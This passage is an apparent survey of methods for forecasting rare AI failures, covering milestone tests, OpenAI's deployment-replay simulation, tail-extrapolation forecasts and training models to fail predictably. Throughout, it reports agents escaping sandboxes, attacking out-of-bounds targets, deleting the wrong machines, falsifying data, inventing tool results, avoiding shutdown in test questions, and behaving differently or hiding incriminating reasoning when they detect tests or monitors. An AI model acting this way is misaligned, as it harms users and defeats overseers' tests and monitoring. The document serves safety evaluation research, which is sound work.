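Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less as testing continues. The developers of one command and control system corrected it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

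### Clean tests of separate steps

Testers can test the later parts of a long task without running the earlier ones by starting the agent from a prepared state. Some evaluations of dangerous capabilities already do this. They divide a task, such as setting up an agent's own infrastructure, into a series of milestones and test the agent a few times at each. If the agent never gets past any of them, the result is a *clean sheet*, because success is the harmful event in these evaluations.

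An agent must succeed at every milestone to complete the task, so the risk from a single attempt may be tiny, but an agent in use can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts a record with no successes can support conclusions about. It uses published results from 2024, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

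The calculation resembles the rule of three. If the chance of success is the same at every milestone, 40 failures in 40 runs are compatible with a chance of up to 8.8% per milestone, at 97.5% confidence. The risk then grows faster if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, because it needs only four successes in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four in a row.

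| | Failure erases progress | Progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts for which the record certifies a risk of at most 1% | 169 | 10 |
| Risk over 169 attempts, if each has an 8.8% chance of success | under 1% | over 99.9% |

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. A computer-assisted proof extends the 169 attempts to 185. Both figures and the limit of ten come from the same test results, so a tester who is wrong about whether the agent keeps its progress could certify an agent that is almost sure to complete the task.

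The amount of testing required also grows at very different rates depending on how much progress a failure erases. To show that the risk is at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 clean tests if failure erases all progress and 16 million if it erases none.

Progress can carry over from one agent to another in ways that testers didn't plan for. A backup that one agent switched off stays off for the next, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could build on one another's discoveries. When many copies work in the same environment, it seems safer to assume that they keep their progress.

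All these certificates also depend on deployment being no riskier than the test. At every point in real use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than it was when the test started it from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the test doesn't check it. It would be false if the agent learned from its failures or reached a milestone in a more favourable state than the one the testers prepared. The researchers also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. They cite an earlier study in which milestone tests sometimes underestimated how often agents completed whole tasks.

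A shared cause can also make the assumption of independence false. Suppose 8.8% of environments contain a leaked administrator password, and the agent passes every milestone with the password and none without it. If testers use a fresh environment for each run, they will measure an 8.8% chance at each of the four milestones. Multiplying the four chances gives a risk of 0.006% for a complete run, but the true risk is 8.8%, because an agent that passes the first milestone has the password and will pass the rest. If the milestones could be linked in any way, 40 clean tests of separate steps limit the estimated risk of a complete run no more tightly than 40 clean tests of the whole task, which leave a possible risk of up to about 9%.

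## Can replaying past use show how often a new model will misbehave?

Running more tests narrows the statistical uncertainty about a failure rate, but it doesn't correct for differences between the tests and the work people delegate. Suppose agents misbehave mostly when something blocks their task, such as a missing password, so a developer fills half of a test suite with blocked tasks. In real use, only one task in 100 is blocked.

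| Rate of misbehaviour | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks | 5% | 2% |
| Other tasks | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Test suite (half blocked) | 2.5% | 1.05% |
| Real use (1% blocked) | 0.06% | 0.12% |

In the tests, the new model appears less than half as risky as the old one, but in real use it is twice as risky. Running the same suite more times would not correct this ranking.

Test runs are often shorter than real ones, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

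In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that replays past user conversations with a new model in place of the old one. It deals with the choice of tasks and with evaluation awareness, but does less about task length. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

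### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Fix a procedure for recognising each known kind, in practice a set of instructions to another model that acts as grader. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
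5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so their main results concern chat rather than delegated tasks. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involve misaligned conduct, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

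For three of the four models, the researchers made or reconstructed forecasts and compared them with real use. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later found two mistakes in its analysis, and correcting them made the method look worse.

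### How close the forecasts came

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

Those percentages are 12 and 7 cases out of 13. The cases come from three releases and cover only harmful content, because the usual test doesn't measure the rest. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and the usual test in two. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the usual test in 16. The simulation's advantage is probably real, but 13 cases are too few to show how large it is.

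Three of the usual test's six misses involved extremist content. The test never detected any model producing it, so it couldn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall. The actual rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. The simulation predicted the direction of all three changes correctly, although it forecast a final rate of only 1.3.

Forecasting the rate is harder than forecasting its direction. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some GPT-5.4 forecasts were much more accurate than that and some much less, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

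| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of three.

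That simple assumption did well overall. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better, and the results didn't support it. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, it came closer in eight cases out of 11, and where the rate changed less, in three out of nine. Old rates predict well when little changes, but a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

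To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without simulation errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more faithful but can't control what users will ask next month.

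A forecast can match the measured outcome even when both are wrong, because both depend on the same grader. If the grader misses half of the invented tool results, it will presumably miss about half of them both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. The comparison also requires the developer to keep its methods stable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol (the safety report published with the model) says that the company couldn't fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT because it had since changed the simulation so much.

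The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested on only one known case. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misaligned conduct that the researchers know of in these ChatGPT releases. When they later ran the search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it found the behaviour. They found nothing new in real use of GPT-5.4. They estimate that the search can detect behaviour that occurs in at least about one in 35,000 replies, assuming it finds anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

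Outsiders can run a rougher version of the replay without OpenAI's records. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor rose from 1.75 with OpenAI's records to 2.44 with WildChat, and they correctly identified the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Do models notice the test?

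The researchers gave finished conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for any discussion of how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
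|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-bench, a standard coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The first column measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and the other two measure whether it brings up being tested unprompted. Standard tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that looked like tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

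Awareness of testing may be higher than these averages in the situations that matter most. According to a reply in the discussion of the paper's forum version, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated use. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A model could therefore suspect a test in very few conversations overall, but in a large share of those where it might do harm.

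Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an AISI test in which Astra worked on a simulated hacking challenge that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes attacked targets outside the challenge anyway. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test overstates the real danger. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their permitted limits.

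The same test shows that a rate can depend strongly on one detail of the set-up. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither figure would be a safe forecast for a customer whose instructions fall in between.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, references to being in an evaluation appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

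### Replaying agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A candidate model that takes over last month's database migration needs a database to work on. The original database has changed since then, and letting an untested model act on a live one could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator was given the original run so that it could return the same result when the candidate took the same action. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the run, access to past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The researchers applied the method to about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents, mostly to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in place of those agents.

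To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the additional information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The rate was lower for later models, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra, but the judge was also a newer model, so the simulations hadn't necessarily got worse.

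Realistic-looking runs don't guarantee accurate rates of misbehaviour. But when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error.

OpenAI grades an agent's misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. In the simulation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found level-3 actions in 0.01% of replays for both the new model and its predecessor.

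The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents. In the simulation, Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted files on three others and killed the processes running there, possibly destroying unsaved work. But OpenAI published no rates for this comparison, and some of the replayed runs came from employees already using an early version of Sol. OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol, particularly on long runs.

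OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both Astra and Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays at level 3 (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), so Astra's rate was 53% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from roughly 30% to 70%.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks because Astra may have behaved better when it recognized a test. It showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model mentioned a test, and the reduction was about the same, at 57%. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation, but the check can't exclude cases where a model noticed the test without mentioning it.

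The other reason is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning to judge misbehaviour. OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. The monitor may therefore have flagged Astra less often partly because it missed misbehaviour it would have recognised in Sol. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for customers, who give their agents different work.

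### Rare failures and week-long runs

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a vendor's customers sent ten million messages a day, a failure just below that threshold could happen almost 50 times a day without showing up in the forecast. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations. It would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and by the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it.

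Even if the sample contains a severe failure, the monitor may miss it. OpenAI tested its agent monitor on 21 real runs that people had graded level 3, and it flagged them 97.6% of the time. To test how well it would detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, the company removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the level-3 cases as level 3, though it rated 95% of them at least level 2. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases rated level 3 or 4, so a new kind of severe failure could easily have been rated as minor and gone unreviewed.

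Long tasks pose a more basic problem, because the method replays only the model's last turn, meaning everything it does after the user's final message. Suppose the migration takes a week and the engineer sends the agent a message every morning. A replay of Friday starts with the database as the old model left it on Thursday. If the new model would have switched off the backup on Tuesday, the backup is still on in the replay, and a deletion on Friday looks easy to reverse.

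If the engineer's only message comes at the start, the replay covers the whole run. The simulator then has to generate a week of consistent responses, and the original run helps less and less as the new model takes a different path. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates, but the finding is preliminary, and they haven't tested whether it holds for agents that work for days.

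Past use also can't include tasks that people delegate only once a more capable model is available. OpenAI noticed its long-running model's sandbox escapes only after employees had begun using the model. The researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work if models' abilities changed suddenly.

Random sampling also gives weaker evidence if a system can choose to misbehave very rarely. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* examines this possibility.

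OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming for rare or severe risks, with people or other models trying to provoke a failure. A red team can show that an agent will delete a customer's only backup under some conditions, but not how often customers will create those conditions, because the testers chose them.

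## Can near misses forecast failures that tests have not shown?

Suppose a vendor runs its migration agent once on each of 1,000 test databases and nothing goes wrong. On one of those databases, the agent may have had a 1% chance of deleting the only copy of the orders, but the record of that run looks the same as if the chance had been zero. If the vendor could measure these chances, it could learn how close the agent came to failing even when no run failed.

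*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) presents a way to use such near misses. The method measures the *elicitation probability* of each test input, which is the chance that the model's answer to that input will show a given behaviour. A model picks its words partly at random, so an input that got a safe answer once may later get a harmful one. The method extrapolates from the inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to the still riskier inputs that a large deployment will contain.

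### From near misses to a forecast

For each input, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability p and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but the score has no limits, so a line through the scores can never predict a probability above 100%. The researchers then rank the inputs by score, keep the top ten, and estimate how rare each of those scores is. In a test of 1,000 inputs, they estimate that about one input in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top one, and about one in 100 scores at least as high as the tenth.

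If S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, the method assumes that among the riskiest inputs its logarithm falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Ordinary least squares gives a and b. To forecast the riskiest of n deployment inputs, the researchers look for the score Q that only one input in n exceeds:

log(1/n) = aQ + b, and therefore Q = −(log n + b)/a

(The last step in the paper reads log n − b, which is a mistake.) Converting Q back to a probability gives p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

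Suppose the riskiest input in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The line through these two points has a = −3.32 and b = −11.98.

| Number of inputs | Riskiest input's p | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10% | 2.30 | −0.83 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 32% | 1.15 | −0.14 |
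| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 56% | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Each time the number of inputs grows tenfold, the score rises by the same amount and −log p halves. No input in the test failed more than one time in 100, but the forecast is that 100,000 inputs would include one that fails about one time in three.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n inputs, as in the table. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, one input in 10,000 exceeds 10%, and about one in 540,000 exceeds 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that the behaviour appears at least once when the model answers each input once:

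aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the same compounding formula as for an agent's actions, except that each input has its own probability. In the example, the aggregate risk over 10,000 inputs is about 44%, although the worst input has a risk of only 10%. Many inputs with small probabilities account for the rest.

A vendor who collected one answer for each of 1,000 such inputs would see no failures about 94% of the time. The vendor could then use the rule of three to conclude that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which allows anywhere from 0 to 30 failures in a deployment of 10,000. The line gives a definite estimate from the same inputs, but it requires many more answers per input and an assumption about the shape of the tail.

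### Why a straight line?

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Suppose someone draws many large batches of inputs and notes the highest score in each. For a wide range of distributions, these highest scores follow one of only three patterns, however the ordinary scores are distributed. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution. Under it, the chance that a batch's highest score exceeds x is

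1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

and μ and β set the location and spread. When x is very high, ε is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Its logarithm is −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x with slope −1/β. The chance that any single input exceeds x is smaller by roughly the number of inputs in the batch. That moves the line down without changing its slope.

The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern rather than one of the other two, or that the ten highest scores from a small test are far enough into the tail for the approximation to work. Jones and colleagues defend the choice by analogy with the training of language models. As developers use more computation for training, the logarithm of the model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation, and that loss is itself −log of a probability. Searching through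 more inputs for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so log(−log p) might likewise fall linearly with log n. This analogy makes a straight line plausible, but the method has to be judged by how well it forecasts.

### Forecasts of harmful answers

Jones and colleagues first tested forecasts of misuse. They took 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a model without the usual safety training write 100,000 prompts for each, all meant to extract the answer. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with measurements. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

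The researchers could make so many measurements because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of each piece of a particular harmful sentence gives the exact chance that the model will write it, without sampling any answers. This calculation leaves out other wordings that give the same information. To forecast behaviour frequency, the researchers therefore used the chance of a single key word, given the beginning of the sentence. This chance is higher, but an attacker could exploit it only by writing the start of the model's answer.

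For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores. This baseline, which they call log-normal, extrapolates from typical inputs instead of the riskiest ones. The table shows average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale, and includes the experiments on misaligned actions described below.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 47 | 240 |
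| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The bell curve underestimated the riskiest inputs' scores only moderately, but an error of that size causes a huge error in the estimate of how often inputs cross a threshold.

The error factor for the worst prompt was also high, at 47, but many of the probabilities were extremely small, with some plots going down to 10⁻⁴⁰, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. If that share covers the same forecasts as the table, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Forecasts based on larger tests were more accurate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare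 language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line tends to overestimate.

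Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring what a developer would want to know. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 answers when harmful ones were too rare, and counted how many contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5, whereas assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test was off by a factor of three. In some cases, a deployment prompt elicited the key word more than half the time although no test prompt had. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

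The method can also help plan tests. A red team with a fixed budget can generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the choice changed the highest probability by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Forecasts of power-seeking choices

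An engineer who delegates a migration is more worried about what the agent does unprovoked than about misuse, which needs an attacker. The second set of experiments used 100,000 ordinary system prompts as inputs. These are the standing instructions a company uses to set up a model as, for example, a legal or medical assistant. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency offers the model a choice between analysing the agency's existing policies and creating new ones from scratch. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

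The line's average error in forecasting the worst system prompt was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But those averages include questions that needed no forecast because some test prompt had already made the model choose the misaligned option. On the other questions, the line had a much smaller advantage, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The line underestimated the worst prompt 24% of the time, while the bell curve did so about 90% of the time.

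These questions were synthetic, with two possible answers each, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choices may not match its behaviour in open-ended work. An agent that picks "accept the shutdown" on a test may still kill a monitoring process during a migration because the process is using too much memory.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. But many lakes turn abruptly colder at a certain depth, which shallow measurements may not reveal, and the method could miss a sudden change in the same way.

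Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, derived mathematically how such surprises affect the forecast and split its error into noise, curvature and missing kinds of input.

The noise comes from random sampling. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, although the test may include a one-in-5,000 input or nothing rarer than one in 300. When the line is fitted to ten scores, this chance variation makes the forecast too high on average, even if the true tail is straight. For a deployment 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast matches what one should expect from a deployment 4.6 times that size. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates, and why their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further. Assigning the rarities differently would remove the average error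 but not the random variation between forecasts.

Curvature error occurs when the tail isn't straight. The line is too low if scores climb faster and faster among rarer inputs, and too high if they level off. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found that the direction of the error could change with the size of the test. One score was the chance that a small model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast of this score was too low from tests of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000.

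The third source of error matters most for severe failures. Suppose the agent handles one input in 100,000 very badly because it is of a rare kind, such as a database that stores its own backups. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none of these, but a deployment with a million inputs will contain about ten. The line then describes only ordinary databases, however carefully it is fitted. If scores on common inputs carry no information about the rare kind, no other forecasting method could do better with the same test.

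Checking that the test inputs resemble real ones overall is also not enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that differ by any amount, once the deployment is large enough. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to hold back a model, but a low forecast is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

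Schwarzer and Niekum also checked forecasts for eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on 85,601 prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. The risk was again an answer that begins with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true highest probability was five to 246 times the prediction. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. In the Gemma 3 family, this ratio was 55 for the smallest model, five for the next and 246 for the largest.

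These figures overstate the usual error, because they come from the worst deployment size for each model and from a very small test of 44 prompts. They still show that developers can't rely on the method's tendency towards caution as a safety margin. The method can err high or low depending on the model, the behaviour and the size of the test, and a developer can't know which in advance.

### Training models to fail predictably

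The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, a program randomly splits a large set of inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment. It fits the line to the test scores and measures how far the line's predictions are from the highest deployment scores. Training then adjusts the model to reduce that error.

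Training a model only for forecast accuracy is dangerous because the model can become more predictable by failing more often. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast improved greatly, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising the chance of failure on an input. A penalty also keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

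Most of the language experiments used a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 contained text an algorithm had optimised to break the model. A test of 44 prompts usually had none of these, and a deployment of 891 usually had some, so forecasts for the untrained model were too low by design. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error on the logarithmic scale shrank about eightfold. Training the model directly to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six.

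The model also became far safer on this measure, with the highest leak probability falling by about 40 orders of magnitude. This makes the better forecast less impressive, since it now concerns a risk that hardly exists. Squeezing the scores closer together also makes a forecast more accurate, even when the tail is no straighter than before. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this effect in a later version of the game, the trained model's forecasts were worse than the original's. They treat the adjusted figure as a diagnostic rather than a conclusive result, but it suggests that the main method mostly shrinks the tail and does little to straighten it.

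They therefore tried a gentler version that keeps the scores near their original values and spread. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, roughly halving the typical error. After discounting the squeezing, the factor fell to 3.5 in the password game and barely changed on the toxic prompts. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of toxic prompts that the model hadn't trained on. This seems to be the best evidence that training can make a tail more regular, though the gain is modest.

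In an earlier attempt on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved at all four model sizes, by large factors at some, but the models had stopped giving usable answers and mostly produced strings of asterisks. The penalty meant to keep their answers normal was applied at the wrong point in the text. Schwarzer and Niekum rightly don't count these runs as successes, because the chance of offensive output is easy to predict when a model produces no meaningful text.

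A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covers only the first piece of the answer, so the model might have learned to leak the password a few words later. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer answers from a larger model before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after. A developer who trained a migration agent this way would need a similar check, using a measure of harm that was not used in training.

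The procedure is also of limited use to a developer who needs only one forecast. To train the model, the developer must score enough inputs to fill the mock deployments, and could then look at the highest scores directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be worthwhile when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests, for example for each new customer.

### From single answers to whole runs

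In most of these experiments, the model gave one short answer, but the mathematics also allows longer tasks. An input could be a whole assignment, with its database, instructions and permissions, and p could be the share of runs on that assignment that destroy data. Schwarzer and Niekum took a small step towards this with an agent that crosses a grid of 64 squares while avoiding traps. They scored each layout by how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one. Training improved the forecasts even when it relied on a few sampled attempts per layout. But each attempt lasted at most ten moves, and they checked the forecasts against exact scores computed from the grid's rules, whereas nobody can compute the exact chance that an agent will lose a customer's orders.

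A vendor would have to estimate each input's elicitation probability, p, by running the agent on it repeatedly, which quickly becomes too expensive. In the invented example, the tenth riskiest of 1,000 inputs has a p of 0.01%. If the inputs were database migrations, the agent would destroy data in that one about once in 10,000 runs. Running each of the 1,000 migrations 100 times at $20 a run would cost $2 million, and the ten riskiest would produce only about two failures in total. Most of those ten would have an estimated p of zero, where the score is undefined, so the vendor would have no line to draw.

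Jones and colleagues suggest using fewer samples by stopping tests early on inputs that look safe, or by importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the estimate for that change. Stopping early works when the risky inputs soon stand out, but at a failure rate of 0.01%, a dangerous database looks like a harmless one for thousands of runs.

Reading p directly from the model's probabilities works only for one step at a time. A vendor could save the state of a migration just before a deletion and compute the chance that the agent's next command removes the orders. But the agent reasons before it acts, and its reasoning differs from run to run, so the result would apply to only one of a great many paths.

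The other option is to replace the probability with a graded measure of how close each run came to disaster. This needs far fewer runs, but such a measure is hard to find. OpenAI's scale for misbehaviour has only five levels, too few to fit a line through ten different scores. For migrations, the measure might be the amount of data that existed in only one copy at some point during the run, or the number of deletions that the permissions blocked. Either would help if data loss usually follows from a gradual loss of safeguards, but would give no warning if an agent worked flawlessly for six hours and then mistook the live database for the test copy.

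Using the cost of the damage as the score would bring back the problem of curvature. If losses have a heavy tail, with a few disasters thousands of times as expensive as the typical accident, a straight line through the ten largest losses will tend to underestimate the worst ones. Taking the logarithm of the cost can straighten some heavy tails, but there is little data on agents' accidents to check whether it straightens theirs.

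Even a good score would extend the forecast only to more tasks, not to longer ones. If customers start delegating week-long migrations, the vendor has to measure the scores again on runs of that length. The formula for aggregate risk also assumes that runs don't influence each other, which was not true of the agents that shared a message board.

For long tasks, the most practical version may be to keep measuring after release, which Jones and colleagues mention as an extension. Each week, a vendor could restore copies of recent migrations in a sandbox, score them, and rerun those that came closest to losing data. The inputs would come from real work, including longer assignments as customers begin to delegate them. If the highest scores climbed faster than predicted, the vendor could stop the deployment before the first loss, provided that near misses preceded it.

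## Can rare failures be made common in tests and still counted correctly?

With ordinary sampling, measuring a one-in-10,000 chance of failure to within about 10% takes roughly a million runs. *Importance sampling* can take far fewer. The tester alters the agent so that it fails often, then corrects the count for the alteration. The main alternative, *splitting*, leaves the agent unchanged and restarts it from the runs that came closest to failing. Researchers have tried both on language models, but so far only on short outputs.

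### Weighting each failure

Since language models assign probabilities to the text they write, a tester can take a run by the altered agent and calculate how likely the original agent was to produce the same run. The ratio of the two probabilities is the run's weight, and the estimate is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the number of all runs:

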